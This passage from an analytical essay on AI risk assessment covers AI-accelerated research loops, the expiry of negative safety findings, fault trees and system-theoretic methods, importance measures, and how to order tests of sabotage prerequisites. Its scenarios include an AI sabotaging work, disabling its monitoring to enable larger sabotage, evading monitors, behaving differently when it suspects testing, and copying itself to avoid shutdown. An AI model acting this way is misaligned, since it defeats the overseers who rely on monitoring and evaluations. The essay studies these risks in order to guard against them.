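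The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links. Suppose making AI 10% better speeds up AI research by 5%, and that extra speed makes AI a further 8% better. The links have gains of 0.5 and 1.6, so the loop has a gain of 0.8. Measuring only one link does not show whether the loop will run away.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates AI's share of the company's AI research and development work. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled the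 tasks from internal records, and Claude itself rated them.

Google's October report, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here includes both AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors and systems that do so alone.

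The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to, because one measures the share of work AI does and the other measures how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because AI-led work takes time and supervision, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

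Both companies' findings mainly concern the first link, from better AI to faster research. The second link, from faster research to better AI, could be weak if progress depends mostly on computing power or if the remaining problems are harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The benchmarks show rapid progress, such as a model that could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, but capabilities could also improve this way without a feedback loop.

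Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University were already divided over AI's growing role in research. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some see it as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration may be coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The 2026 figures make it hard to argue that AI's role is small, but they do not show that the gain is above 1.

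### Dispositions and reliance

AI systems help to train and test their successors, so a harmful disposition could pass from one generation to the next. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that under full recursive self-improvement, which has not yet happened, occasional alignment failures could build on each other, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control. So far, newer Anthropic models have attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated scenarios, though part of the improvement may be because the newer models are more likely to suspect they are being tested.

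Whether misalignment compounds depends on how much of it developers correct as well as how much each generation of models inherits. Suppose each generation would be 1.5 times as likely to misbehave as the one before, but developers find and remove half of the problem each time. The gain per generation is then 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the problem shrinks. If they remove only a quarter, the gain is about 1.1 and the problem grows.

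Reliance on AI can make its errors harder to correct. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an AI agent writes code, people add it to the company's code base, and the agent reads that code as context for its next task. Over months, tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If that judgement is biased, the bias can enter the tests meant to catch it.

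A growing workload can have a similar effect without anyone becoming careless. Suppose reviewers can properly check 100 changes a week, and the agent submits 100. If submissions grow by 10% a month and the number of reviewers stays the same, after a year the agent will submit 314 changes a week, and reviewers will be able to properly check less than a third of them.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any company has these problems. Anthropic is also taking steps that could counteract the loop. It now publishes measurements of how well it oversees its agents and plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, which could help if the evaluators notice declining oversight early enough.

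### When negative findings expire

A scenario with a feedback loop can produce its own missing prerequisites. For example, evaluators may correctly find that a system lacks the ability to carry out long tasks (K), which rules out sabotage by that system. The system may still speed up the research that produces a successor with K. The path set {K} was valid for the system they tested, but it doesn't protect the company from the successor a year later.

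A loop also shortens the time for which such a finding is useful. Suppose sabotage requires a system that can complete 32-hour tasks, and the best system manages 4 hours. If the length doubles every six months, a system will reach 32 hours in 18 months. If AI also speeds up research so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the three doublings take 6, 4.8 and 3.84 months, which is less than 15 months in total. (The pattern cannot continue forever, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 30 months.)

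The other path sets can also stop holding. The set {S, D} holds only while the system cannot act unnoticed and somebody effectively watches its work. A small act of sabotage could disable the monitoring, which would make D true and permit a larger act. An analyst who treats D as fixed background will miss this route.

Findings can become outdated gradually or suddenly. Oversight may erode over months as reviewers fall behind, but when a company replaces its model, a finding about the old model's capabilities provides little evidence about the new one's. Carlucci and colleagues call this a *model swap discontinuity*, because the safeguards may still suit the previous model. A negative finding should therefore come with a retest date and a list of changes that would void it immediately, such as a new model, new permissions or a large increase in unreviewed work.

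### Models that include time

The simplest way to include a loop is to copy the tree for successive periods. In the example of staff trust, the absence of checks this month can depend on last month's trust:

Yₜ = cₜ OR (dₜ AND Xₜ₋₁)

Xₜ = aₜ OR (bₜ AND Yₜ)

No arrow now leads back to an earlier month, so the diagram is acyclic and the usual methods work. If b and d hold throughout, a breakdown in month 1 leaves the checks lapsed in month 2 and every month after that. The analyst has to state what was true at the start, which settles the choice between the least and greatest solutions. The diagram also grows, because six basic events over twelve months become 72, most of which depend on their own earlier values. A loop that completes several rounds within a month will look slower than it is. A *dynamic Bayesian network* also has a copy of each variable for each time step, but it uses probabilities.

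*Availability Analysis of a Loop Structured System* (Matsuoka, 2024) applies a related method to a fuel cell that powers its own fuel supply. The cell needs a battery to start but not to keep running. Matsuoka's formula for whether the cell is running therefore uses the battery's state at the moment of starting, not its present state.

*Dynamic fault trees* add gates for the order of events and for spare parts. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a switch that activates a backup. If the switch fails before the main unit, the backup never starts, but a later failure does no harm. The analyst therefore lists *cut sequences*, which specify the order of events, instead of cut sets. But dynamic fault trees do not automatically handle loops, and Ruijters and Stoelinga's formal definition excludes events that depend on themselves.

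Analysts often convert a dynamic fault tree into a *Markov model* to calculate probabilities. The model consists of possible states and the rates of moving between them. If the order of events matters, the number of states grows very quickly. Three events that can each happen once need 16 states, six need 1,957, and ten need nearly ten million. Software can often merge some of these states.

A Markov model can represent a loop because it allows the system to return to an earlier state. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that effective oversight lapses and, if it has lapsed, an 18% chance that somebody restores it. In the long run, oversight is missing 2/(2 + 18), or 10%, of the time, which matches the original probability of D. If staff come to trust the system and the chance of restoring oversight falls to 3%, oversight is missing 40% of the time and the chance of sabotage rises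 to 3.4%. The calculation assumes that the chance of each change depends only on the current state, so an analyst who thinks a long lapse is harder to repair than a short one has to add more states.

*System dynamics* replaces yes-or-no events with quantities such as trust, unreviewed code and research speed, and uses equations to describe how they affect one another. It can represent loop gain, delays and gradual decline. However, the modeller has to choose every equation and estimate its parameters, and when the gain is near 1, a small error can change the forecast from stability to runaway growth. The method also doesn't produce minimal cut sets, so it is less useful for deciding which negative findings would rule out the scenario.

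This approach suits scenarios without a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligence with an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken political and economic systems until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. A fault tree could include the shock as a basic event, but whether the shock is enough to cause collapse depends on the damage already done. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to analyze this route but does not measure how strong the feedback is.

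### A study that set fault trees aside

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees for their June 2026 study of AI coding agents inside a developer and decided against them. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, so they miss dangers that arise when every part works as intended. They also object that these methods assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They did not think they could quantify the risk either, because there is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, no record of catastrophic cases, and no mature test of AI dispositions.

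They used three other methods instead:

- *STECA* (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) examines a planned system of control for missing responsibilities and feedback.
- *STPA* (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) asks how an instruction, or the lack of one, could lead to harm.
- *FRAM* (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm.

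Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the arrangements that AI developers and regulators describe in public. Developers describe rules for their agents, but the documents do not show who keeps those rules up to date. If nobody does, many reasonable exceptions could together make the rules much weaker without anyone noticing. The documents also name someone who can expand a system's use, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The companies may have filled these gaps in ways they have not made public.

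The STPA analysis includes a case in which the people in charge correctly decide to stop a system but act too late, because the warning or the decision took too long. In the FRAM analysis, several safeguards can weaken together because the same pressure to save time affects them all. Another finding is that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

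The study has substantial limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed a generic company from public documents, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. Other analysts could reasonably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. Some of the candidate scenarios came from language models, so the list may be skewed. Carlucci and colleagues also did not rank the hazards, because they lacked the data to estimate how likely or severe each one is. For sabotage, the most important limit is that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which is not true of an AI system that deliberately evades its monitors.

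### Fault trees as one tool among several

Some objections to fault trees are too broad. A fault tree does not require a broken part. In the sabotage tree, a person can misdirect a system that works exactly as designed. A fault tree also does not require a triggering event, which is a feature of event trees. It does need a top event that either happens or does not, but an analyst can define one for a gradual process, such as "the company can no longer reverse the AI system's changes within a week".

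The objection about interactions is stronger. An analyst can add "the order to stop comes too late" to the tree once someone has thought of it, but drawing gates is not a good way to discover delays and loops, which STPA and FRAM are designed to look for. But a fault tree shows which combination of negative findings would rule out sabotage, and a list of hazards does not.

Two of the study's four authors, Fillingham and Kryś, also worked on the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which was inspired by the Reactor Safety Study's use of fault trees. Jackson and colleagues agree that current risk models cannot accommodate all the variables and changing interactions that matter for AI. They conclude that the field needs to combine several research traditions because none is sufficient alone.

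A company could use STPA or FRAM to look for loops and then draw a fault tree for a period short enough that the loops have little effect. If oversight erodes over months, a tree for the next two weeks can treat D as fixed, but an analyst would have to divide a yearly tree into shorter periods to do the same. If a loop can complete many rounds within days, even a two-week tree may be out of date before evaluators finish their tests, and the company needs a model of the loop itself.

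## Choosing which prerequisite to test first

Evaluators seldom have time to test every event in a tree before the system changes, so they have to choose which to test first. According to Touzet and colleagues, what AI researchers quantify depends more on what they can measure than on which steps of a scenario matter most. Jackson and colleagues say there are few systematic ways to compare the importance of different scenarios. Comparing events within a single fault tree is easier, because the analyst can calculate how much each one matters, but different ways of calculating this lead to different choices.

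### Three importance measures

An *importance measure* is a number saying how much a basic event matters to the probability of the top event. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, points out that risk managers need such numbers whether analysts solve the model with trees or with binary decision diagrams. Three are especially useful here:

- *Birnbaum importance* is the probability of the top event if the basic event is present, minus its probability if the basic event is absent.
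- *Risk removed* is the share of the top event's probability that disappears if the basic event is absent.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the probability of the top event if the basic event is present, divided by its current probability.

With the original probabilities and independent events, the sabotage tree gives:

| Event | Sabotage if absent | Sabotage if present | Birnbaum importance | Risk removed | Risk achievement worth |
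|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful aim | 0.52% | 10.4% | 0.099 | 66% | 6.9 |
| M: misdirected by a person | 1.04% | 10.4% | 0.094 | 31% | 6.9 |
| D: nobody watches | 0.87% | 7.25% | 0.064 | 42% | 4.8 |
| S: can act unnoticed | 0.73% | 4.64% | 0.039 | 52% | 3.1 |
| K: can carry out long tasks | 0 | 3.02% | 0.030 | 100% | 2.0 |
| W: understands its situation | 0.73% | 2.03% | 0.013 | 52% | 1.3 |

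Birnbaum importance ranks A first, M second and K fifth. Risk removed ranks K first and M last. Both rankings are correct. Sabotage is impossible without K, but a system that has K is still unlikely to commit sabotage, so having K raises the probability of sabotage by only three percentage points. A harmful aim is unlikely, but finding one would raise the probability of sabotage to more than 10%.

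A simple formula connects the two measures:

risk removed = Birnbaum importance × P(event) / P(top event)

K overtakes A because it is five times as likely to be present, so ruling it out removes more risk. An event's own probability has no effect on its Birnbaum importance. Birnbaum importance is therefore useful for deciding which surprise to guard against, while risk removed is better for deciding which negative finding would be most reassuring.

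Engineers often use a measure close to risk removed, called *Fussell-Vesely importance*, and sometimes use the two names interchangeably. It is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event is complete, divided by the probability of the top event. For A, Fussell-Vesely importance is 69% and risk removed is 66%. The first is higher because it includes cases in which the system has a harmful aim and a person also misdirects it. Removing A would not prevent sabotage in those cases.

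### What a test is worth to a decision

Importance measures don't account for what the company will do with the test result. Suppose that deploying the system is worth 1, sabotage subtracts 100 and not deploying is worth 0. The company should then deploy only if the probability of sabotage is below 1%. The probability is currently 1.5%, so without further evidence the company should not deploy.

The *value of information* is the expected gain from letting a test result guide the decision. To calculate it, the analyst works out the best decision for each possible result, averages the payoffs, and subtracts the payoff of the best decision without the test. Here a test can help only by finding a prerequisite absent, because finding it present would confirm the decision not to deploy. A perfect test of A has a 90% chance of finding A absent. The probability of sabotage is then 0.52%, and deploying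 is worth 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, so the test is worth 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43.

| Perfect test of | Chance of finding it absent | Sabotage if absent | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 90% | 0.52% | 0.43 |
| S | 80% | 0.73% | 0.22 |
| D | 90% | 0.87% | 0.12 |
| W | 40% | 0.73% | 0.11 |
| M | 95% | 1.04% | 0 |

M has the second-highest Birnbaum importance, but testing it alone is worthless because the probability of sabotage would stay just above 1% even if the evaluators established that nobody would misdirect the system. Finding W absent would be enough to justify deployment, even though W has the lowest Birnbaum importance.

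*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) makes the same distinction for choices between sites. A factor with a large effect on a probability may not change which site is best, while one with a smaller effect may. The paper recommends focusing further analysis on factors that could change the decision. It traces this use of the value of information to work in the late 1990s by Felli and Hazen and, in safety assessment, by Pörn, and says that engineers have paid this approach little attention.

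Safety regulators and space agencies often make decisions by comparing an estimated risk with an acceptable level, as the company does here. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) notes that importance measures do not show whether an event could change such a decision, and fills this gap by connecting them to the value of information. *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* (Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith, 2018) applies the idea to systems not yet built. Engineers use the same importance measures before and after construction, but at the design stage they also need to know whether one component's failure or success could turn acceptance into rejection.

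Values for single tests can also be misleading when tests are combined. Borgonovo and Cillo therefore consider the joint worth of groups of events, using a loss-of-coolant accident in a reactor as their example. In the sabotage example, testing A alone is worth 0.43 and testing M alone is worth 0, but testing both is worth 0.86. This is because there is an 86% chance that both are absent, and sabotage is then impossible, since {A, M} is a path set. An evaluator who dropped M because testing it alone is worth 0 would miss this.

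Test errors can also change the ranking. If the test for A misses 40% of the systems that have a harmful aim, a negative finding leaves the probability of sabotage at 0.94%, and the value of the test falls from 0.43 to 0.06. The value reaches zero at a miss rate of 46%. A test of K that misses 20% of capable systems still has a value of 0.30. Dispositions are generally harder to test than capabilities, which is a reason to test K before A even when perfect tests of the two would have nearly the same value.

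### The cheapest order

Suppose evaluators want to find out whether the cut set {K, A, S, W} is complete, and can stop as soon as they find one of its events absent. Perfect tests of K, A, S and W cost 10, 8, 4 and 1, in hundredths of the value of deployment. The cheapest approach is to test in rising order of cost divided by the probability of absence:

| Event | Cost | Probability of absence | Cost / probability |
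|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| S | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| A | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
| K | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

The evaluators always pay for the test of W, and they pay for each later test only if all the earlier events are present. The expected cost is:

1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.5

In reverse order it would be 14.2. The rule works because any order that breaks it can be made cheaper by swapping two neighbouring tests. For example, testing S before A costs 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 on average, while testing A before S costs 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.4. The swap doesn't change the expected cost of the tests before or after the pair.

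The rule does not carry over to the whole tree, because an absence that breaks one cut set may leave others intact. Let tests of M and D cost 3 and 2. The ratios then put the events in the order D, W, M, S, A, K. M comes early because it is cheap to test and usually absent, but its absence rules out nothing unless A is absent too. Even if the evaluators skip tests that no longer matter, following this order costs 8.9 on average. The cheapest plan postpones M:

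1. Test D. If somebody effectively watches the work, test W and then, if W is present, S. If either is absent, sabotage is impossible.
2. If the system can still get past oversight, test M, and then A if M is absent. If both are absent, sabotage is impossible.
3. If there is a source of harmful intent, test K.

This plan costs 7.6 on average, starting with D and leaving K until last. If the evaluators can run only one test, K is still the best choice, with a value of 0.40 after its cost. If they can continue until they know whether sabotage is possible, the plan is worth about 0.91 after costs.

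Computer scientists and engineers call this *sequential testing*. *Sequential testing of complex systems* (Ünlüyurt, 2004) describes the general problem as learning the state of a system by testing its components one at a time when each test uses resources. The problem also comes up in manufacturing, telecommunications and distributed computing. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews twenty more years of results. *Optimal Testing Procedures for Special Structures of Coherent Systems* gives efficient methods for some simple structures, such as an AND gate over several OR gates, or a system that works if at least *k* of its *n* components work.

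One simple method is to settle each branch before starting the next. This gives the cheapest order for trees with one or two layers of gates, and for trees with three layers if all the events are alike. The sabotage tree has three layers and unlike events, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest order, but comparing the alternatives confirms that it does. A computer can make that comparison by considering every combination of events being present, absent or untested. The number of combinations grows from 729 for six events to about 3.5 billion for twenty.

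### Which questions would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee named earlier events that would change their estimate of this risk, and the researchers turned these into 75 precise forecasting questions.

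Eight superforecasters first narrowed the list of questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions in the main survey, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts each answered a random selection of the same questions. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 17%.

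McCaslin and colleagues call their measure value of information, but it concerns beliefs rather than decisions. They measure how far each possible answer would move a forecast, weight each change by the probability of that answer, and divide the total by the forecaster's total uncertainty about extinction. A score of 100% would mean the answer settles whether extinction will happen. On the same measure, A scores 20% in the sabotage example, K 14%, D 9%, M and S 8% each, and W 2%. A overtakes K, and M scores almost as well as D although testing M alone would never change the company's decision. A company should therefore not use these scores to choose a test without checking what it would do with each result.

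Some of the highest scores in the survey were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does not reduce the risk (by 2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their assets, voting or moving freely (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
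| High AI investment, with alignment still very difficult and too little political attention to safety (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether alignment succeeds. But the groups were so small that one person could determine a ranking. The second event's score in the table among superforecasters comes from one forecaster who thought the event 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. No difference between questions within either group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

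McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average, according to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Without the top-scoring question, they would still be about seven times as informative, going by the published averages. However, the comparison is biased towards the new questions, because most of them had passed a filter that the same superforecasters helped to apply, whereas the researchers chose the website questions for their popularity.

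An earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, looked for questions that might settle the disagreement between sceptics and people worried about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people from each side discussed possible *cruxes*, meaning events that would change their minds if they occurred. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned participants were all experts. The two groups' views hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

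One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this only 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely, and would worry somewhat less if it did not happen. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides. Several popular topics did worse, including whether AI would speed up short-term economic growth and whether governments would require tests before deployment, which both had no value for the median member of either group.

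The sceptics' highest-scoring crux was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. The concerned group's second-highest was the same question about respected alignment researchers. Either change of mind would be evidence about the level of risk, so it could be a good question for forecasters. It would not belong in a fault tree, because it would not help to cause a catastrophe.

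Scores for single questions also leave out how the answers combine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* acknowledges that the project did not ask how the cruxes were correlated. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four leading questions. Their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four bad outcomes occurred, and 0.3 times as high if none did. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel to estimate risks under specific scenarios for AI progress, which partly separates the danger of rapid progress from other dangers.

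### When the probabilities are guesses

A ranking to two decimal places can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. In the sabotage example, A ranks above M on Birnbaum importance only because the analyst thinks A is more likely. With the distributions used earlier to represent the analyst's uncertainty, Beta(1, 9) for A and Beta(1, 19) for M, M ranks above A in 32% of random draws. The zero value of testing M is just as sensitive to the estimates. If the probability of A were 0.09 instead of 0.10, ruling out M would lower the probability of sabotage to 0.94%, and testing M would have some value.

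It isn't obvious whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts made in 2022 against 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Individual estimates also change. Two superforecasters in the conditional trees project sharply raised their estimates of the probability of extinction between the main survey, where the superforecasters' average was 0.25%, and the survey about combinations, where it was 0.94%.

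An analyst can start with the tree's structure alone. *Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) treats structural measures as a separate class. One version sets every probability to 0.5 and counts how often an event decides the outcome. For each event, there are 32 combinations of the other five. K decides the outcome in 15 of them, D in 9, A and M in 5 each, and S and W in 3 each. These counts stay the same whatever probabilities analysts assign to the events, but they do not measure risk.

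The next check is to recalculate the value of each test under other plausible assumptions. The table does this for perfect tests in four versions of the example. In the second, sabotage costs 50 instead of 100, so the company would deploy unless a test gave it a reason not to. In the third, the capabilities are nested, so S requires K and K requires W. In the fourth, the evaluators already know that the system can carry out long tasks.

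| Test | Original | Sabotage costs 50 | Nested capabilities | K already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

K is the safest first test as long as evaluators do not know whether the system has it. Its value is at least 0.25 in each of the first three columns, while A, D and M each have no value in at least one. Testing A has no value when the capabilities are nested, because sabotage is then more likely and its probability is still 1.15% after a harmful aim is ruled out.

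The last column is the most relevant to a system that already works on day-long tasks. No single test can justify deploying such a system, so ranking the tests one by one is useless, and the evaluators have to choose a path set and test all of it. Perfect tests of A and M together are worth 0.86, and perfect tests of S and D together are worth 0.72. But if the tests for A and S each miss 40% of the systems that have the property, those values fall to 0.10 and 0.17, making S and D the better pair. Improving the test for A or S may then be a better use of the evaluators' time than running either test as it is.
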